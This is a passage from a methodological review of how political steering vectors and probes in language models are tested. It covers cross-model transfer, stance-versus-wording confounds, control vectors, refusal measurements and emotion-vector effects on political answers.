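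The same method can also produce directions that behave differently across models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered 14 models along a contrast between two groups of moral concerns that psychologists have linked to liberal and conservative views. Only four models shifted as predicted when answering a question about their political ideology. The paper attributes this partly to the noise in a single question and partly to training that discourages models from stating a political position.

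Comparing relations avoids the problem of different spaces. If one model's space were a rotated copy of another's, every direction would differ but the angles between directions would not, because for any rotation R

cos(Ru, Rv) = cos(u, v)

Kozlowski and colleagues used this approach on eight models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Ministral families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they took the 528 cosines between pairs of axes under the liberal persona and subtracted those under the conservative one. The correlation between these differences averaged 0.84 across the 28 pairs of models. Because they correlated differences, general similarities such as "kind" being close to "good" in every model did not inflate the figure.

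Learning a map between the two spaces comes closest to moving the direction itself. Sadeghi and Becker ran the same neutral texts through models A and B and fitted a linear map in each direction:

h_B ≈ M·h_A + m and h_A ≈ N·h_B + n

A steering direction v is a difference between activations, so the constant m cancels and model B receives Mv. A probe w needs the other map, because its score in model A is

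w·h_A ≈ w·(N·h_B + n) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + constant

The probe for model B is therefore Nᵀw. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, transferred probes for truth and sentiment kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUC of the target model's own probe. If the target's own probe had an AUC of 0.97, the transferred one would have about 0.88 to 0.93. Transferred steering directions kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own direction, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases.

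Some of the loss may come from the maps, which fitted the texts about truth and sentiment less well than neutral text. Even a map that fits well can be useless for changing a model's behaviour. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, translated activations from a small model to a larger one with a cosine similarity of about 0.97. Adding the translated activations to the larger model at low strength had no clear effect on its answers, and replacing its own activations with them made the answers worse. This experiment transferred whole intermediate states of a reasoning problem, which is harder than transferring one direction.

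Transfer has worked better elsewhere. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moved steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to the 8-billion version, where in most cases their effects were similar to the originals. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) learns a rotation between two models from one set of words, tests it on words with different stems, and compares it with a rotation learned from mismatched pairs. A political study could use the same control.

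No published study appears to have mapped a political direction from one model to another. If one did and the direction worked, it could still be a direction for wording. In the opening 90/10 example, the difference in means is a + 0.8b, where a is stance and b is wording, and a linear map turns it into

M(a + 0.8b) = Ma + 0.8Mb

The map transfers both the stance part and the wording part of the direction to the new model, and the wording part's share may grow. Suppose vocabulary is easier to match between models, so the map preserves 90% of the wording part but only half of the stance part. The direction's cosine with stance then falls from 0.53 to 0.33.

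### What agreement between models can't rule out

The persona effect appears in eight models, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one model's training or architecture. But the models probably learned from much of the same public text. If liberals and conservatives use different words in that text, the models could all learn the same association between wording and politics.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) used a toy model to show how training text can produce a direction. They trained a one-layer model on sequences of two facts, in which either both facts were correct or both had random answers. Knowing whether the first fact was correct helped to predict the second, and the model developed a direction that separated true from false. Similarly, a model trained on political text could use one variable for the writer's side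 to predict both positions and vocabulary. Training would separate the two only to the extent that positions and vocabulary vary independently in the text.

Shared wording can make models agree more closely than a shared representation of stance does. The table shows this with two hypothetical models that both follow the 90/10 example, with independent noise. It gives the correlation between their scores for the same texts when both use the same kind of direction.

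| Direction in both models | Correlation between the models' scores |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.82 |
| Wording only | 0.80 |
| Stance only | 0.50 |

The clean direction gives the lowest agreement because stance is a weaker signal than wording in these activations. When a text's wording and stance conflict, the difference in means puts it on the wrong side in both models about 77% of the time, so when the models agree on such a text, they are usually both wrong.

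Research on truth directions suggests that agreement between models might be most misleading at early layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) separated a direction that reverses for negated statements from one that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the other about 10%, but by the middle layers the non-reversing direction was stronger. Two models compared at an early layer could therefore seem to represent truth similarly because both respond to negation. The persona differences in Kozlowski and colleagues' study appeared only from about halfway through the models, so an equally superficial explanation is less likely there, but vocabulary can still influence later layers.

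Kozlowski and colleagues also compared the persona effect with partisan writing. They trained two models with word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector. One model learned from liberal news, podcasts and campaign emails and the other from conservative ones, with about 69 million tokens per side. They built the same 33 axes in both models and subtracted one model's cosines from the other's. These differences had an average correlation of 0.64 with the persona differences in the eight language models.

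This is good evidence that a persona prompt brings out associations found in real partisan text rather than arbitrary ones. It can't show that those associations are independent of wording, because word2vec learns only which words occur near each other. The context window here was at most four words on either side, so word2vec didn't represent the position a whole sentence takes. The corpora may also differ in register, since the liberal outlets include general news organisations such as CBS News and NPR, while the conservative ones include opinion sites such as Townhall.

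A few axis pairs may also account for much of the correlation. The liberal–conservative axis, which changed by far the most in Llama 3.1 8B, appears in 32 of the 528 pairs. If those 32 differences had a typical size of 0.5 and were identical in two systems, while the other 496 had a typical size of 0.1 and were unrelated, the overall correlation would be about 0.62. These sizes are invented, but they fit the average change of about 0.10 reported for Llama. If this axis does account for much of the correlation, the match with partisan text could mostly mean that each side describes itself favorably. Recomputing both correlations without the liberal–conservative axis would show how much agreement remains on the other concepts.

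To find out whether models share a wording cue, researchers could refit the direction in each model and use it to score the same crossed set. If the models all place texts by stance even when each side uses the other's vocabulary, a shared vocabulary cue can't explain their agreement. It would also help to include models trained on text in which that vocabulary has no link to party. Pairs of small models would be enough, with one trained on ordinary political text and the other on the same text after swapping the two sides' preferred terms in half of the documents.

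## Using steering as evidence of what the direction means

If conservative steering makes a model's essays more conservative, the direction affects what the model writes. But a vector that mixes stance with wording, as in the opening 90/10 example, changes both at once, and a rater of the finished text sees only the combined effect.

Suppose an unsteered model writes, "Congress should leave the minimum wage where it is, because many small firms can't afford an increase." With steering, it writes, "Washington wants to bleed small businesses dry with yet another wage hike." Steering has made the text more combative, but both sentences oppose an increase. A judge would probably still rate the second as more conservative.

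Side effects like this are common. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) steered three models toward and away from 11 behaviours, one of which was endorsing statements against LGBTQ rights. A language model then scored the texts on 15 features, such as formality, emotional tone and use of evidence. The feature changed significantly in 424 (86%) of the 495 combinations of model, behaviour and feature. Researchers often check for damage from steering using perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is, but its correlation with any feature was at most 0.38.

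### What different vectors would do

The table shows how four kinds of vector would affect a model when a researcher tries to steer it toward conservative positions. A judge rates the model's free text, and it also answers "agree" or "disagree" to political statements.

| What the vector changes | Rating of the text | Rating of a plain paraphrase | Agreement with conservative statements | Agreement with liberal statements |
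|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | More conservative | More conservative | Rises | Falls |
| Style common among conservatives | More conservative | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Tendency to agree | Depends on the prompt | Depends on the prompt | Rises | Rises |
| Reliability of the output | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | Moves toward 50% | Moves toward 50% |

Steering that only makes a model's answers less reliable can look like a change of stance. If an unsteered model agrees with 80% of liberal statements and 20% of conservative ones, and steering makes half of its answers random, the figures become 65% and 35%, so the model seems to have moved to the right. Subtracting the vector instead of adding it would help distinguish the two effects. A stance vector would then push the model left, while a vector that only makes answers random would still move both figures toward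 50%.

### Comparison vectors of equal size

The simplest control is a random vector of the same length. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models on seven behaviours, such as refusal and sycophancy, and compared the real vectors with this control and two others. The second control came from the same examples with shuffled labels, and the third disturbed unrelated output as much as the real vector did. The real vectors had substantially larger effects than all three controls.

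A baseline of this kind is necessary because random vectors can produce part of an intended effect. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), random vectors produced modest gains on a few tasks, including a general-knowledge test.

However, a direction can also beat a random vector because it changes wording. A random vector of 4,096 numbers typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given direction, so it has almost no wording component. The difference in means from the opening 90/10 example has a cosine of 0.85 with the wording direction. At equal length, it would change wording about 50 times as much as the random vector, and could easily have a larger effect on a judge's ratings through wording alone.

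*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) shows with a non-political example that a random control can mislead. It compared vectors meant to make a model perform a particular task with other vectors of equal length. In Llama, the intended vector had an effect of 0.824, and the four comparison vectors had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In Qwen, the intended vector had an effect of 0.544 and a random vector 0.175, but three non-random comparison vectors had effects of 0.612 to 0.665. The Qwen vector would have looked specific to its task if the random vector had been the only control.

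A political study therefore also needs vectors for style alone, such as calm versus combative or formal versus casual. Researchers can compute these from texts labelled by style and adjust their strength, as *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) describes. The texts should have no political content. If a combative-style vector raises the conservative rating almost as much as the political vector does, the rating is poor evidence of ideology.

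### Removing style before judging stance

Another check is to rewrite every output, steered and unsteered, in the same plain style before judging it. The rewriting model shouldn't be given any indication of which outputs were steered. The judge should then identify the position on the issue instead of rating how conservative the text sounds. Both minimum-wage sentences above would become something like "The writer opposes a higher minimum wage", and the apparent effect would disappear.

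A model that rewrites sentences may introduce errors by softening strong positions or guessing the position from partisan vocabulary. Researchers can test for this with a crossed set, which pairs each side's vocabulary with both positions. If the model rewrites sentences containing "living wage" to favour a raise even when the originals opposed one, the paraphrases aren't reliable enough to use.

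Researchers can also correct the style during steering. Adarsh and colleagues added a second vector that pushed a feature such as formality back toward its unsteered level. This reversed about 78% of the unintended changes across six features, and the model still preferred the same one of two answers in about 93% of cases. The 93% figure could stay high even if the steering effect shrank a lot, because it counts only which answer the model preferred.

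One version of their method first removes the part of the style vector that lies along the behaviour vector. A political study should be careful with this step, because if the political vector already contains wording, removing the overlap would cause the correction to leave that wording in place.

### Fixed answers in both directions

Asking the model to agree or disagree with a statement leaves little room for style, but the vector may still affect the answer word instead of the position. Let c be the change toward conservative positions and y the change in the tendency to agree. Then agreement changes by

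y + c on conservative statements, and y − c on liberal statements

The political effect, c, is half the difference between the changes in agreement on conservative and liberal statements, and the general shift toward agreement, y, is their average. If steering raises agreement by 30 points on conservative statements and by 10 on liberal ones, c is 10 points and y is 20. A questionnaire containing only conservative statements would have shown the full 30-point rise, making the political effect look three times as large as it is.

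Steering tests also need to be run with the answer labels swapped. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* changed which label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the steering effect did not reverse. A political vector with the same flaw would seem to change a model's position when it only made the model favour the label A over B.

### Length, coherence and strength

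Kim and colleagues found that liberal steering lengthened essays on some issues. Length can influence a judge because a longer essay has room for more arguments, so it helps to compare essays of similar length. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* used a neutral prompt as long as its political ones to confirm that prompt length did not cause the political prompts' effects.

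Strong steering can also make text repetitive and introduce false claims, as *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2026) found with summaries. Incoherent answers and refusals can be mistaken for a change of position on tests such as the Political Compass Test, so researchers should count them separately.

A steering strength that seems safe when chosen may not be safe on new data. Raj chose strengths that kept losses on three general benchmarks within a set limit, then tested those strengths on new questions. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings still had the intended effect and stayed within the limit. That share rose to 72.7% with a limit of 3 points.

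Raj divides the length of the added vector by the average length of an activation to compare steering strengths across layers and models. This ratio doesn't show how unusual the change is along the steered direction. In *The Neutral Mask*, the average Democratic and Republican tweets are 0.166 apart on the partisan direction, while steering along it at α = 6 should move the score by 6, or 36 times that gap. Real tweets don't produce activations nearly that far along the direction, so the steered text is weak evidence of how the model normally uses it. Steering within the range between the average liberal text and the average conservative text would be more informative.

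Judging vectors by how well they steer can even favour one that tracks wording. Braun found that steering is more reliable when the differences between individual pairs of examples point the same way as their average. A contrast set that repeats one wording difference in every pair would produce very consistent differences, so its vector might steer better than one from a carefully varied set.

### Three tasks for the vote-score direction

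Zhang's 2025 paper steered Llama-2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with name-based probes like those of Kim and colleagues, then measured the effect on three tasks.

In the first task, the models judged whether 240 statements leaned liberal or conservative. GPT-4o-mini had written the statements, which covered six issues, in the names of 40 lawmakers. Llama-2 labelled most of them conservative when Zhang steered it strongly to the left, and most of them liberal when Zhang steered it to the right. Zhang interprets this as a change of viewpoint, because the same statement seems more conservative to someone further left.

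The table gives the correlation between steering strength and the average label for different numbers of steered attention heads. According to the paper, a negative value means leftward steering produced more "conservative" labels.

| Model | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
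| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

The paper codes conservative labels as −2 and liberal ones as +2. With that coding, the pattern it describes in Llama-2 would make these signs positive, so either the coding or the signs must be reversed somewhere. This doesn't affect the contrast between models.

Each correlation comes from seven averages, one for each steering strength. With seven points, a correlation must be above about 0.75 or below about -0.75 to be significant at the 5% level, and five of the 15 are not significant. The correlations also don't measure the size of the effect, because averages that rose steadily from 0.01 to 0.07 would have a correlation of 1.

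In Llama 3.1, leftward steering usually produced more "liberal" labels, the opposite of the pattern in Llama-2. Zhang suggests that Llama 3.1 uses one direction for both its own ideology and its perception of bias. But steering might just make the word "liberal" more likely. To test this, a researcher could ask the steered model whether liberals or conservatives would object to each statement. If steering changes the model's viewpoint, its answers to this question should shift toward "conservative", whereas a push toward the word "liberal" would favour that word in both questions.

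The second task was to say who a liberal or a conservative would vote for in the next presidential election, Joe Biden or Donald Trump. With the liberal persona, all three models chose Biden almost regardless of steering. With the conservative persona, rightward steering made Llama-2 more likely to choose Biden. Llama 3.1 shifted in the expected direction, and Qwen changed little.

Zhang suggests that voting may depend on other representations, or that training on human feedback may limit the effect of steering. The liberal persona is a poor test of either idea, because the question is what a liberal would probably do, and a model steered to the right could still correctly answer "Biden". For the conservative persona in Llama-2, the shift toward Biden might be the result of steering damaging the model, since less reliable answers would include fewer votes for Trump. Steering with a random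 vector of equal size would help test this.

In the third task, Llama-2 had to rewrite the 240 statements neutrally, and GPT-5 rated the results. Steering left or right shifted the ratings in the same direction. One leftward rewrite of a statement about transgender students added a reference to "systemic oppression", while the rightward version was incoherent. The phrase makes a political claim, but it is also typical liberal vocabulary, and the ratings don't distinguish the claim from the vocabulary.

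Zhang used fixed answers in two tasks but did not reverse the questions. Zhang excluded steering strengths of ±30 from the voting task because they often made the text incoherent, but included them in the other two tasks. The paper reports no tests with random or style-only vectors, no paraphrasing before judging and no control for length.

### What the images add

Zhang's 2026 thesis applies the direction learned from politicians' names to images. The model, Qwen3-VL, converts an image into tokens that pass through the same layers as text, so the probe can score them. Across 550 official portraits from the 116th Congress, the average score correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.54. The correlation was 0.58 for 1,367 images that members had posted on Twitter, with scores averaged by member.

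The portraits contain no partisan vocabulary, so wording in the input can't explain their scores. Zhang acknowledges that the model may still recognise the politicians. It may also use visible traits related to party, such as gender. The Twitter images include graphics and memes, which may contain text.

The thesis also reports scores for 25,000 ordinary photographs from Unsplash, a photo-sharing site. City crowds, public transport and Pride symbols scored as liberal, and cattle, cowboys and petrol stations as conservative. A photograph of cattle doesn't express a position on any issue, so the direction must carry cultural associations as well as any positions it represents. Tam found similar associations when steering changed which cities the model recommended.

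Zhang steered image generation in Janus-Pro, a model that produces both text and images. For the prompt "A politician", leftward steering softened the facial expression and rightward steering made the posture more rigid. For "Hillary Clinton", at strengths of ±100, the figure wore a Zhongshan suit, a style associated with Chinese communism, in the left version and a black leather jacket in the right version. Zhang presents these as examples and reports no blind ratings or comparison with random vectors. The examples show that the vector can alter images, but a stereotype of communism is an odd result for a direction based on votes in Congress.

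Transfer to images makes it even less likely that the direction is just a list of memorised scores. But names, party, vocabulary and cultural symbols occur together in public text, so a direction that mixed them would also transfer widely.

### Ideological depth and refusals

When a model resists steering, the direction may be wrong, or the model may refuse to express the position. Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, treat such resistance as a sign of low "ideological depth". They define depth as both a model's ability to follow political instructions without failing and the richness of its political features in a sparse autoencoder.

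Kabir and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on 126 political questions, using steering vectors fitted to another 874. When told to answer as a conservative, Llama often refused, especially on contentious social issues, while Gemma usually complied. Under conservative steering, Gemma moved steadily toward conservative answers and never refused. The researchers report that steering mainly made Llama refuse more often rather than answer more conservatively, although its average refusal rate was only 5.5% to 10.5%, depending on the steering method and whether the prompt included an argument.

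They also found that, on average, a statement made 7.3 times as many features fire in Gemma as in Llama. The paper calls these political features, but the count includes any feature that fired on a political statement, and descriptions of Llama's features often contained words such as "technical" and "procedural". The two models also had different autoencoders, and an autoencoder's design can determine how many features fire. Tam's, for example, allowed exactly 64 for each text.

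Kabir and colleagues tested whether missing features cause refusals by setting 71 of Gemma's most important political features to zero. Refusal rates, which had been at most 3% on any topic, rose to as much as 17%. The researchers conclude that a model may refuse to argue a position because it is unable to, even when no safety rule forbids it.

The result supports this conclusion for Gemma only if removing other features has less effect. The paper reports no comparison with 71 equally active non-political features, and notes that the removal may have made the model worse at following instructions in some cases. The experiment also can't show why Llama refuses, because safety training could produce the same behaviour in a model with many political features.

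Of the listed checks, Kabir and colleagues counted refusals separately and tested several steering strengths. Paraphrasing was less important because they used fixed answers. However, they don't report separate main results for the questions where "yes" was the liberal answer. They compared two political steering methods but report no comparison with a random or style-only vector. Of the full set of 1,000 questions, 29.9% concerned welfare and poverty and only 0.5% concerned gun control, so a vector for attitudes to welfare could have had much of the same effect as one for ideology.

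### Emotion vectors and political answers

*Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Hollbeck, Peters et al., ICML workshop, 2026) examines whether emotion vectors can change a model's political answers. Researchers can find these vectors in the same way as political ones. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) describes internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

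The political test was the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voter-advice questionnaire. The user agrees, disagrees or stays neutral on policy statements, and the tool ranks parties by how closely their official positions match the user's answers, as *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) explains.

Hollbeck and colleagues first screened the emotion vectors with a diagnostic and checked whether each model's political answers varied enough to measure an effect. Their main results come from Mistral 7B, which met both conditions. Qwen 2.5 7B gave locked answers on 89% of the statements and Gemma 2 9B on 95%, leaving few answers that could change.

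In Mistral, positive emotions moved answers to the left and negative ones moved them to the right. The ranking of parties stayed the same in all 84 steered conditions. Hollbeck and colleagues conclude that the bias affects concrete policy questions but not partisan identity. But a ranking is also less sensitive than individual answers. If the leading party matches six more answers than the next, at least three answers must change before it can lose its lead.

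The effect might occur because positive emotions make the model agree more often, which researchers could test with reversed statements. The emotion vectors might also overlap with a political direction. With a cosine of 0.3, an emotion vector would move the activation along the political direction 30% as far as a political vector of equal length. If the answers still moved to the left after researchers removed that overlap, emotion could affect them without that political direction.

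A political vector that moves answers to the left may not be specifically political, because its liberal training texts may have been more cheerful or approving than its conservative ones. To support the claim that it is, researchers should show that it affects political answers more than emotion vectors of equal size do, and that it keeps most of its effect after they remove the emotion vectors' directions from it.

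Hollbeck and colleagues also tested a vector for duty-based versus consequence-based moral reasoning. In Mistral, it changed answers about moral dilemmas in the predicted direction, but the effect did not carry over to either of their two political tests. This suggests that not every vector that affects Mistral's behaviour also shifts its political answers. The comparison is useful, but it does not test political style.

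Their design covers several of the listed checks by using non-political comparison vectors, fixed answers and a range of steering strengths. Screening for locked answers is worth adding to the list. If emotion vectors don't change Qwen's chosen answers, that isn't evidence that a political vector is specific, because hardly any answers could have changed. Recording the probability of each answer could reveal smaller shifts even when the chosen answer stays the same.
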